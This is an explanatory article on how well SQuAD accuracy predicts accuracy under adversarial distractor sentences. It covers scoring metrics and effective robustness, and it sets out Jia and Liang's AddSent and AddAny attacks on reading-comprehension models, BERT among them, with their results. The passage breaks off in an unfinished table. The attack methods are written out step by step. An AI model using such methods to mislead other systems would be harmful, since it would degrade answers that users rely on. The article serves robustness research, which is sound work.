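# How well standard accuracy predicts adversarial accuracy on reading-comprehension benchmarks

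## The SQuAD task, the two scores and the ways to measure the gap

Reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given passage. From 2016 the standard benchmark was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), and researchers mostly compared systems by their average score on its test questions, which come from the same source as the training questions. Then Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to each passage, and the average score of sixteen published systems fell by about half. Whether a system that does better than another on the original passages should also be expected to do better on the altered ones depends partly on what "better" means. Researchers have measured the gap between the original and adversarial scores in several ways, which can rank the same two systems differently.

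### The task

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD from English Wikipedia articles. They ranked the articles by PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page, sampled 536 from the top 10,000, and split them into paragraphs. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting each answer in the text. Every answer is therefore a span, a continuous stretch of the passage, and a system picks the words where the answer starts and ends rather than composing its own.

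The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the interface disabled copy and paste. But workers could still see the passage while they wrote. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* that questions written this way share many words with the important sentences of the passage, which a system can exploit.

Rajpurkar's team split the data by article, 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for development and testing, so a test passage never comes from an article in the training set. The version most experiments use, v1.1, has 87,599 training questions and roughly 10,000 in each of the other two parts. For those two parts, other crowdworkers supplied at least two more answers per question. (A later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds questions that the passage does not answer. "SQuAD" without a number means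 v1.1 from here on.)

The training and development questions are public, but the test set is not. According to the official SQuAD site, teams must submit the model itself to the organisers, who run it on the hidden questions and post the result on a public leaderboard. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, counted more than 17 industry and academic teams in the first ten months. Researchers came to use the leaderboard to show that new neural architectures improved on earlier ones, usually by a few points.

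Because teams submitted working code, researchers studying robustness could later run the same systems, in their original configuration, on test sets created after submission. There was also reason to worry about adaptive overfitting, because so many teams competed on one fixed test set. People keep the changes that raise the test score, and some of those changes may only suit that particular set of questions.

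### Scoring an answer

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "Tesla moved to Prague in 1880" and the question is which city Tesla moved to. The correct answer is "Prague", but a system predicts "Prague in 1880".

Exact match gives this prediction zero, since the two strings differ. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. One of the three predicted words is in the correct answer, so precision is 1/3. The prediction contains every word of the correct answer, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

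$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 1}{\tfrac{1}{3} + 1} = 0.5$$

Both metrics ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". When a question has several accepted answers, the scoring script compares the prediction with each and keeps the highest score. A system's exact match score is the share of questions on which its prediction matches an accepted answer, and its overall F1 score is the average of its F1 scores on the individual questions. Papers usually give both on a scale from 0 to 100.

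F1 compares answers as bags of words, ignoring their order, and a system that gets half the questions perfectly right can have the same average as one that gets every question half right. An answer fails exact match even if it differs only harmlessly in where it begins or ends. Rajpurkar and colleagues saw this when they scored people, using one worker's answer as the prediction and the remaining answers as the truth. People got 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the test set, and most of the mismatches were like "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A score of 100 is therefore not a realistic ceiling on either metric.

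### The adversarial score

Jia and Liang write the ordinary score, which they call standard accuracy, as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(a, f(p,q)\big)$$

where $D$ is the test set, $p$ a passage, $q$ a question, $a$ the correct answer, $f(p,q)$ the answer that system $f$ predicts, and $v$ the F1 between the two. When $D$ comes from the same source as the training questions, this is the in-distribution score.

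An adversary is a function $A$ that takes an example, and optionally the system under test, and returns an altered example $(p', q', a')$. The adversarial score is the same average over the altered examples:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(a', f(p',q')\big), \qquad (p',q',a') = A(p,q,a,f)$$

The $f$ inside $A$ means that the adversary can depend on the system being tested. If it can query the system, it can try several alterations and keep whichever does the most damage, so every system faces a slightly different test. Keeping the worst result also lowers scores by chance. Suppose a reader misses 5 percent of questions at random, whatever the passage looks like. If that reader gets five versions of every question and only the worst result counts, the failure rate is 23 percent ($1 - 0.95^5$), even though none of the alterations had any effect.

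Jia and Liang require the adversary to meet two conditions for the adversarial score to be meaningful. The altered example must be valid, meaning that a person reading $p'$ would still judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$. It must also be "close" (their quotation marks) to the original, but they don't specify a distance.

That vagueness is hard to avoid with text. In image recognition, where adversarial examples first became a research topic, the adversary adds noise too faint for a person to notice, which more or less guarantees that the correct label stays the same. But changing one word of a passage can change its meaning completely. A paraphrase would be the direct equivalent of faint noise, but reliable paraphrases are hard to generate. Jia and Liang instead leave the passage, question and answer as they are and append one new sentence. For the question "What city did Tesla move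 to in 1880?" they give the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." This sentence is about a different person and year, so the answer is still Prague. To confirm that such an example is valid, one only has to check that the added sentence doesn't contradict the correct answer.

An image classifier fooled by faint noise treats two equivalent pictures as different. A reading system fooled by a distractor sentence makes the opposite mistake of treating two different statements as equivalent, which Jia and Liang call overstability.

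### Natural and adversarial shifts

Researchers call any difference between training data and test data a distribution shift, and adding distractors is one way to create such a shift. A shift is adversarial if someone designed it to make a system fail, and natural otherwise. For example, if crowdworkers write questions about Amazon product reviews under the same instructions that produced SQuAD, the shift is natural, even though the text changes and perhaps the vocabulary and the kinds of answer do too.

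Researchers draw the boundary between adversarial and natural test sets in slightly different places. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, reserve "adversarial attack" for edits to an existing test sample that make it harder for models but no harder for people. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the images are unmodified, even when the test set contains only photographs that one particular model had misclassified. By that rule, questions that people write and keep because a model got them wrong would also count as natural. For reading comprehension, it seems more useful to classify test sets by purpose, so that one assembled to defeat a model counts as adversarial even if it is written in ordinary English.

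### Measuring the gap

We can compare the measures using four made-up systems. The last two columns use a trend line, explained below, fitted to many other systems.

| System | In-distribution score | Adversarial score | Drop | Share lost | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 30 | 43% | 30 | +10 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 30 | 33% | 60 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 45 | 35 | 44% | 45 | 0 |
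| D | 85 | 38 | 47 | 55% | 52.5 | −14.5 |

#### Drop and share lost

The simplest measure is the drop, the in-distribution score minus the adversarial score. Tran and Kretchmar use it, averaging over attacks when there is more than one. It is easy to read but doesn't account for a system's starting score. A system can't lose more points than it has, so random guessing, which gets about 4 F1 on SQuAD, looks almost perfectly robust. When the adversarial test uses new questions, the drop also combines several causes. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, separate three of them: overfitting to the old test set, the effect of the changed distribution, and chance in which new questions were sampled.

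Dividing the drop by the in-distribution score gives the share of the score lost. This corrects for the starting point, perhaps too much. Falls from 80 to 40 and from 20 to 10 both count as a loss of half, though the second system had few points to lose. The measure is also insensitive near the top of the scale, where a fall from 95 to 90 loses only about 5 percent of the score but doubles the shortfall from 100. In the table, A and B tie on the drop, but B looks clearly better on the share lost.

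#### Slope and R² of a trend line

Both measures describe one system at a time. To find out whether one score predicts the other, you need many systems. The usual procedure is to run them all on both tests, plot each as a point with its in-distribution score on the horizontal axis and its adversarial score on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line. The line behind the table is

$$\text{adversarial score} = 1.5 \times \text{in-distribution score} - 75$$

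The slope of 1.5 means that each extra in-distribution point goes with 1.5 extra adversarial points on average, so the gap narrows as systems improve. With a slope of 1, all systems on the line would have the same gap. The slope doesn't determine the size of the gap, because lines with the same slope can be at different heights on the plot.

R² is the share of the variation in adversarial scores that the line accounts for. It doesn't measure the size of the gap either. R² would be 1 even if every system lost exactly half its score.

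A less obvious weakness of R² is that it depends on how much the systems' scores vary, which matters a good deal for reading comprehension. Suppose systems scatter around the line above with a standard deviation of 5 points. If their in-distribution scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the line contributes a variance of $(1.5 \times 10)^2 = 225$ against a scatter of $5^2 = 25$, and R² is 225/250, or 0.90. If the systems are closer in strength, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the line contributes only 9, the scatter is still 25, and R² falls to 9/34, or 0.26. The same relationship between the scores can therefore produce a weak correlation among a dozen close competitors and a strong one across years of progress.

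Adversarial accuracy also may not rise with standard accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documents tight trend lines on many image datasets but also reports a few distribution shifts with no clear line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can make the correlation negative, as can shortcut features.

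#### Rank correlation

Someone choosing between systems may only care about their order. Kendall's τ compares every pair of systems and counts how many pairs keep their order from one test to the other. With no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A, B and C rank in the same order on both tests, so τ is 1. D beats A and C on the standard test but loses to both on the adversarial test, so including it reverses two of the six pairs and lowers τ to (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

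As a rough guideline, Liu and colleagues treat a τ above 0.8 as high when they compare question-answering benchmarks. Their setting is a bit different because they retrain each modelling approach on each benchmark, whereas adversarial tests normally use a SQuAD-trained system without retraining it. They also warn that interpreting τ often requires looking beyond the overall correlation. τ ignores the size of score differences, so a reversal between systems half a point apart counts as much as one between systems twenty points apart. For A, B and C, τ is perfect even though A scores ten points higher than the line predicts.

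Models with similar scores also swap ranks by chance, because training the same architecture from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), a comparison of benchmarks for compositional language tasks, accounts for this by correlating a test with itself across such runs and treating the result as an upper limit on its correlation with other tests. If a test's τ with itself is only 0.8, a τ of 0.7 with another test is close to the maximum.

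#### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to separate "this system is more robust" from "this system is better at everything". They give the example of one model that goes from 80 to 75 percent under a shift and another that goes from 90 to 76. The model that ends at 76 has the higher score on the shifted data, but it started much further ahead, and they would call the other one more robust. Their definition is

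$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the in-distribution score, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ the score under the shift, and $\beta$ the trend line. In other words, it is the actual score minus the score the line predicts.

A and B both drop 30 points, but they differ in effective robustness. Systems that score 70 in distribution typically score 30 under attack. A scores 40, so its effective robustness is +10. Systems that score 90 typically score 60, as B does, so B's effective robustness is zero. C also gets the typical score for its in-distribution accuracy, so its effective robustness is zero too, even though it drops more than B.

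A's higher effective robustness does not make it the better system to deploy. Suppose A is B after training with a method meant to improve robustness. The method raised effective robustness by 10 points but lowered the adversarial score by 20. To cover such cases, Taori and colleagues proposed a second measure, relative robustness, which is the score under the shift after the intervention minus the score under the shift before it. A useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

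Effective robustness also depends on which models the line is fit to. Taori and colleagues fit it only to models with no robustness method and no extra training data. For question answering, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) fits it to models pretrained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned on SQuAD, with all their parameters updated. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch, and the set varies by experiment. A value of zero therefore means that a model is as robust as its comparison group, which may itself be fragile.

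The choice of in-distribution test can reverse which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on two different datasets, and each group looked more robust when the in-distribution test came from the other group's training data. A model tends to score lower on a test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower score on the shifted test, which the model then beats. The paper corrects for this by predicting from both in-distribution scores at once. The same problem can arise for any question-answering model trained on data other than SQuAD.

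On adversarial test sets, the trend may not be a single straight line. Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on photographs chosen because one model had misclassified them, and the trend bent sharply. Models weaker than the one used to choose the photographs scored close to chance, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models.

#### The probit scale

A straight line fitted to raw scores can predict values below 0 or above 100. The line in the table, for example, predicts −15 for a system that scores 40. Many papers therefore rescale both axes before fitting. The probit scale replaces a score $x$, written as a fraction, with $\Phi^{-1}(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A score of 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 95 percent becomes 1.64. The distance from 90 to 95 is now greater than the distance from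 50 to 60, which fits the intuition that gains near the top are harder to make. The logit scale, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, has nearly the same effect.

Gaps and slopes are harder to interpret on the probit scale than in points. For example, a line with slope 1 on the probit scale that lies one unit below the diagonal predicts an adversarial score of 16 for a system with a standard score of 50, 32 for a system at 70, 44 at 80, 61 at 90 and 74 at 95. The same probit gap is therefore a drop of 38 points at 70 and 21 points at 95. The slope in points also varies, from about 0.8 between 50 and 70 to about 2 between 80 and 95. Slopes from different papers are comparable only if they are on the same scale.

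The choice of scale makes little difference for most of the systems in the table. A's effective robustness goes from +10 to about +8, and B's from 0 to −1. The choice matters more at high scores. A system with an in-distribution score of 95 and an adversarial score of 71 is 3.5 points above the straight line but 3 points below the probit one.

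## Sixteen published systems tested with distractor sentences

Jia and Liang ran their tests on 1,000 questions drawn at random from SQuAD's development set. They designed the attacks using two neural architectures, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble of several trained copies. They then ran the finished method on twelve more systems with publicly available code. They had not run these twelve during development, so the results show whether the attack works beyond the original four systems.

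### How AddSent writes a distractor

AddSent, the main adversary, turns a question into a statement that looks like an answer to it but is about something else. Jia and Liang illustrate this with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Change the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, AddSent returns the original passage.
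2. **Invent an answer.** The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types, such as person, date or abbreviation. Jia and Liang had picked one fake answer for each type by hand. Here the type is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a named entity, and the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. **Make a statement.** About 50 handwritten rules, which operate on the grammatical structure of the question, combine the altered question with the fake answer. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
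4. **Repair and choose.** Five crowdworkers independently fix the grammar of the sentence, which gives up to five versions. Three other crowdworkers throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer. AddSent then runs the system on every surviving version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no version survives, it returns the original passage.

Only the last step queries the system under test, at most five times, and it uses just the system's final answers. The five candidates are rewrites of one statement, so when a system answers correctly with one and incorrectly with another, small differences in wording are responsible.

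### AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

AddOneSent uses the same approved sentences but picks one at random. It never queries the system, so every system faces exactly the same passages.

AddAny adds text that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words and replaces them one at a time. For each position, it tries 20 random common words plus every word in the question, and keeps the one that lowers the model's performance most. In a five-word example, the search starts with "spring attention income getting reached" and ends with "tesla move move other george", after which the model answers "george" to the question about the city Tesla moved to.

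To measure damage, AddAny uses the whole probability distribution that a system assigns to possible answers. For an added string $s$, the search minimises the expected F1

$$\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid p+s,\, q)\; F_1(a, \hat a)$$

where $\hat a$ runs over the possible answers. The F1 of the system's top answer would be a poor guide, because changing a single word usually leaves the top answer as it was and the search can't tell whether it is getting closer. Expected F1 moves as soon as some probability shifts away from the correct answer. The search stops when the top answer shares no words with the correct one. If that hasn't happened after three passes through the ten positions, AddAny adds four new random starting strings and continues for three more passes. The whole process can take thousands of queries per question.

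AddCommon runs the same search without the question words. Jia and Liang included it to test whether they could distract a system without using words from the question.

| Adversary | Text it adds | What it needs from the system |
|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, at random | Nothing |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Answers to up to five queries |
| AddAny | Ten words, including question words | Answer probabilities, up to thousands of queries |
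| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities, up to thousands of queries |

### Scores of the sixteen systems

The F1 scores in the table below are Jia and Liang's. The last column, calculated from those scores, gives each system's effective robustness under AddSent, relative to a straight line fitted to these sixteen systems.

| System | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | Effective robustness |
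|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet Ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 | −0.1 |
| SEDT Ensemble | 80.1 | 35.0 | 46.5 | −3.9 |
| BiDAF Ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | −4.7 |
| Mnemonic Reader Ensemble | 79.1 | 46.2 | 55.3 | +7.8 |
| Ruminating Reader | 78.8 | 37.4 | 47.7 | −0.8 |
| jNet | 78.6 | 37.9 | 47.0 | −0.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader Single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 | +8.5 |
| ReasoNet Single | 78.2 | 39.4 | 50.3 | +1.5 |
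| MPCM Single | 77.0 | 40.3 | 50.0 | +3.1 |
| SEDT Single | 76.9 | 33.9 | 44.8 | −3.3 |
| RaSOR | 76.2 | 39.5 | 49.5 | +2.7 |
| BiDAF Single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | −2.1 |
| Match-LSTM Ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | −7.0 |
| Match-LSTM Single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | −6.9 |
| DCR | 69.3 | 37.8 | 45.1 | +4.8 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 | +0.6 |

Mean F1 falls from 75.4 on the original passages to 36.4 under AddSent and 46.6 under AddOneSent. Under AddSent, the twelve systems not used in developing the tests fell about as much as the other four, and none of the sixteen kept as much as 60 percent of its original score.

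These averages probably understate the effect of a distractor, because some passages never received one. AddSent leaves the passage unchanged if it can't produce an approved sentence, and this seems to have happened quite often in the released data. Hugging Face's page for the data, *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD*, lists 1,787 entries in the AddOneSent file and 3,560 in the AddSent file. Both files include unaltered questions, recognisable by their original SQuAD identifiers. If each file contains all 1,000 original questions, only 787 received a distractor, with an average of 3.3 altered versions each in the AddSent file. If the systems average 75.4 on the other 213, as they do on the full sample, their overall mean of 36.4 implies a mean of about 26 on the questions with a distractor.

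### People on the same passages

To check whether the distractors also mislead people, Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers answer each question by copying text from the passage, then took the majority answer. These answers scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

Most of the 13.1 points that people lose on AddSent come from keeping the worst result across several versions of each question, so the loss is weaker evidence that the test is partly unfair than it appears. If errors were independent, an error rate of 3 percent would grow to about 14 percent over five tries ($1 - 0.97^5$), and to about 9 percent over 3.3 tries, the average that the released files imply. Real mistakes aren't fully independent, since a confusing question stays confusing in every version, so this calculation only roughly estimates the effect. Jia and Liang also found that,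 when people got a question right at first and wrong under AddSent, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in only 27.3 percent of cases.

AddOneSent avoids this problem because it tries only one distractor sentence per question, so its scores are better suited to comparing people with machines. People lose 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen systems lose 28.8 on average. The best of the sixteen, Mnemonic Reader Single, scores 33 points below people.

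Choosing the worst version lowers the systems' scores by another 10 points on average, about as much as it lowers people's, but for a different reason. A trained system normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same passage, so its extra loss comes from sensitivity to the distractor's wording, a real weakness, rather than from lapses of attention.

### Attacks made for one system and used on another

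Jia and Liang ran all four adversaries on the BiDAF and Match-LSTM systems. They also took the altered passages built to defeat one system and gave them to the other three. The rows below marked "others" show the average of those three transferred scores for each system.

| Test | Match-LSTM Single | Match-LSTM Ensemble | BiDAF Single | BiDAF Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
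| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent, chosen against others | 32.3 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 38.4 |
| AddSent, chosen against this system | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny, built against others | 50.7 | 55.2 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| AddAny, built against this system | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

AddAny reduces the four systems' mean score to 6.7, so an attacker with enough access to them can make them fail almost completely. AddCommon, which doesn't deliberately use words from the question, reduces the mean to 46.1.

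A sentence that AddSent chose because it hurt one system also lowers the other systems' scores more than a random approved sentence does. On average, this extra drop is about 60 percent as large as the one caused by a sentence chosen against the system being tested. Many of the same sentences therefore cause errors across the four systems.

AddAny's strings transfer much less. The mean score is 6.7 when systems are tested on strings built against them, and 51 on strings built against the others. The largest transfer effect is between two closely related systems, where strings built against BiDAF Ensemble lower BiDAF Single's score to 25.0. Much of AddAny's effect is specific to one trained system, which makes it a poor basis for ranking systems. BiDAF Ensemble has the highest original score of the four and the lowest under AddAny, but the AddAny scores are all so low, from 2.7 to 11.7, that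 their order means little.

### How well the original score predicts the AddSent score

Jia and Liang don't report a correlation between the original and adversarial scores, but their table contains everything needed to calculate one. The least-squares line through all sixteen systems is

$$\text{AddSent F1} = 0.55 \times \text{original F1} - 5.2$$

and its R² is 0.43. An extra point on the original passages goes with about half a point under AddSent, so on this line the gap widens as systems get better.

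Much of this relationship depends on the logistic-regression baseline, a simple classifier that Rajpurkar and colleagues published with SQuAD. It scores almost 19 points below the next weakest system, and without it R² falls to 0.17. For the remaining fifteen systems, Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores, is 0.33. Of their 105 pairs, 64 keep their order under AddSent, 40 reverse it and one ties, so Kendall's τ is 0.23. Choosing the system with the higher original score from a random pair would identify the more accurate one under attack about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

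ReasoNet Ensemble beats DCR by 11.8 points on the original passages but by only 1.6 under AddSent. BiDAF Ensemble and Mnemonic Reader Ensemble are less than a point apart on the original passages and 12 points apart under AddSent. Effective robustness is +8.5 for Mnemonic Reader Single and −7.0 for Match-LSTM Ensemble. Excluding the outlier, logistic regression, from the fitted line hardly changes these values (+8.4 and −6.7). Jia and Liang suggest that Mnemonic Reader leads because it has a layer that relates distant parts of the passage to each other.

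The table also has five architectures in both single and ensemble versions, which allows a cleaner comparison because the design stays the same. Ensembling, then a standard way to raise leaderboard scores, adds 3.0 points on average to the original score but only 0.5 under AddSent. For ReasoNet, BiDAF and Mnemonic Reader, the ensemble scores the same as the single model or slightly lower under AddSent.

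The R² of 0.17 supports only weak conclusions because it comes from just fifteen systems. The 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.76, which covers everything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Even that interval is too narrow, because the ensembles are not independent of their single versions. Leaving out Match-LSTM Single lowers R² to 0.04, and leaving out DCR instead raises it to 0.33. The original score predicts performance under AddOneSent somewhat better, with an R² of 0.66 with logistic regression included and 0.31 without it.

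The sample of 1,000 questions is a smaller concern, giving each AddSent score a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. As Jia and Liang say, this is negligible beside drops of 30 or 40 points, though the 1.6-point gap between DCR and ReasoNet Ensemble could be chance. The fifteen systems scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Sampling error in the AddSent scores accounts for less than a tenth of that variance, so most of the scatter reflects real differences in how systems respond to these distractors.

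The narrow range of original scores does more to lower R², because the fifteen systems have a standard deviation of only 3.2 points on the original passages, less than the scatter around the line. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020) gives scores for five later systems, which allow a partial test. The last column shows effective robustness under AddSent, calculated from those scores relative to the original sixteen-system line.

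| Later system | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN Single | 84.4 | 56.5 | 46.6 | +5.3 |
| FusionNet Ensemble | 85.9 | 60.7 | 51.4 | +9.3 |
| r-net+ Ensemble | 87.4 | 63.4 | 52.8 | +9.8 |
| SLQA Ensemble | 87.9 | 64.2 | 54.8 | +11.6 |
| BERT Ensemble | 91.5 | 70.7 | 61.1 | +15.9 |

These five rank in the same order on all three tests. Adding them to the original sixteen raises R² from 0.43 to 0.66. If logistic regression is excluded, R² rises from 0.17 to 0.71, even though the scatter around the line stays at about 5 points, and the slope becomes about 1.35. Across this wider range, then, the gap narrows as systems improve.

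All five later systems also beat the original line's prediction, and the margin grows with the original score. Either the true line gets steeper near the top, or the newer systems are more robust for some reason that their original scores don't capture. Twenty-one systems are too few to tell which explanation is right, and Miller and colleagues later tested more than a hundred. The 2017 table does show that, among systems within a few points of each other on the leaderboard, leaderboard order only weakly predicted their order under attack.

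### Which distractors work

For each of the four main systems, Jia and Liang took the questions it originally answered exactly right and compared those it still got right under AddSent with those it now got wrong. In 96.6 percent of the failures, the system took its wrong answer from the added distractor sentence.

The BiDAF systems occasionally predicted an answer longer than any in the development set, where the maximum is 29 words. This happened in 5.0 percent of failures for the single version and 1.6 percent for the ensemble. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer independently, so if it places the start in the original passage and the end in the distractor, the answer includes all the text between them.

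Jia and Liang also read 100 of BiDAF Ensemble's failures to check that the distractors were fair. One distractor could count as an answer, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", and seven had minor grammatical errors. Of the 100 distractors, 75 had a different name from the question, 17 had a different number or date, and 33 had an antonym of a question word. Some had more than one of these changes. Most of the distractors were therefore about a different person or thing, so a reader would rule them out by checking the name.

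Success was more common on questions that were short or shared a run of words with the passage. Of the questions BiDAF Ensemble still got right, 41.5 percent had four consecutive words in common with the original passage, against 21.0 percent of those it got wrong. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7 percent of its successes and 11.8 percent of its failures. Jia and Liang explain the difference in length by noting that AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. In a short question, that may be the only word that ties the distractor to the question, while in a long one many matching words remain.

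Neither feature suggests that a system that resisted the distractor understood the passage better. In the first case, the sentence with the answer may match the question more closely than the distractor does, and in the second, the distractor matches the question poorly.

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested this more directly on a later system with an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD. It used attribution, a method that estimates how much each word of the question contributes to the system's answer. The test used 1,000 pairs of a question and an AddSent distractor, limited to questions the system had answered correctly on the original passage. The distractor fooled the system in 508 of them. Attacks failed 63 percent of the time when the distractor lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, and 40 percent of the time otherwise.

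The same work then repaired some of the failed distractors by restoring the important word. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" changed the answer. Several of the other repairs also moved the distractor to the front of the passage, so the restored word may not fully explain their effect. Still, AddSent replaces words without accounting for which ones a system relies on, and it sometimes fails because it has removed a word that would have misled the system. A system's AddSent score is better read as an upper limit on its accuracy against distractors of this kind.

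### Overstability and oversensitivity

The AddSent errors fit Jia and Liang's description of overstability well. A system that uses a sentence about NBC to answer a question about ABC fails to respond to a change that matters.

The description fits AddCommon less well. Ten common words in a meaningless order don't resemble a statement that answers the question, and they don't change the meaning of the passage. Changing an answer because of them seems closer to oversensitivity, the weakness that Jia and Liang attribute to image classifiers. AddAny is probably a mixture, since its strings are also gibberish but take many of their words from the question. A system can have both weaknesses, and a low adversarial score alone doesn't show which one caused it.

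*DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, tests oversensitivity with one set of paraphrased questions and overstability with another set whose passages contain misleading text. Its baseline systems came close to human performance on ordinary test questions. Their scores fell substantially on the overstability set and less, but still noticeably, on the oversensitivity set. The two losses aren't strictly comparable because the sets contain different questions, but the larger loss on overstability agrees with Jia and Liang's emphasis on it.

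In his 2020 thesis, Jia traces the problem partly to the design of SQuAD. Every question has an answer in its passage, so a system only has to find the span that seems most related to the question and never has to decide whether a sentence really answers it. Suppose a question asks which ABC division handles domestic television distribution. If the passage mentions only one division, that division is the only plausible answer, and a system can find it without checking whether the network is ABC or the distribution is domestic. Those details start to matter when a second division is added.

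## Experiments on how much of SQuAD can be answered by matching words

The usual explanation for why accuracy drops when distractor sentences are added is that models can score well on SQuAD by using shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue, such as the number of words a sentence shares with the question, that usually leads to the right answer in a dataset without comprehension. If shortcuts work on most SQuAD questions, a high in-distribution score could come from either comprehension or word matching, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. From 2017, several groups measured how much of SQuAD can be answered with shortcuts, mostly without using distractors.

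### A system built around two cues

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, started from the rule that the answer should be of the type the question asks for and should be close to words from the question. One of their examples is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage mentions building activity in one sentence and gives "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)" in a later list of examples. A careful reader would connect the two sentences, but applying the rule only requires finding the date next to the church's name.

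Their first system did little more than apply this rule. It gave every span of up to ten words a type score and a context score, and chose the span with the highest total. The type score was based on comparing the span with the phrase that sets the answer type, such as "who" or "what year". The context score depended on how many question words, or words related to them, appeared within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. This system reached 56.2 F1 on the development set, 5 points above the logistic-regression baseline and about 20 below the best systems of the time.

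Their second system, FastQA, used a recurrent network, which reads the passage in order. The researchers added its parts one at a time:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Type-and-keyword system | 56.2 |
| Recurrent network alone | 58.2 |
| With a yes/no mark on passage words that occur in the question | 71.8 |
| With a second, weighted mark for similar words | 74.9 |
| FastQA (also reads the spelling of words) | 76.3 |

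The yes/no mark alone adds 13.6 points, but not all of that gain comes from word matching. Without the mark, the network processes the passage without any information about the question, so its representation of the passage has to work for any possible question. FastQA scored 77.1 on the hidden test set, almost the same as BiDAF's 77.3, even though it lacks the layer that BiDAF and its competitors used to compare passage and question word by word.

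Weissenborn and colleagues also read some of FastQA's answers and found that the rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers and accounted for 35 of 55 errors. They conclude that FastQA and probably other systems mostly learn the rule. The correct answers are weak evidence for this, because comprehension would also have produced them. The errors are stronger evidence. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA took its answer from the words "Tibetan Buddhism", although the passage describes the persecution of Taoism.

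### Removing parts of the question or passage

A system could also use a cruder shortcut and guess from the question alone or the passage alone. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested for this by training existing systems on corrupted data. For the passage-only condition, they assigned questions at random. For the question-only condition, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

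| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
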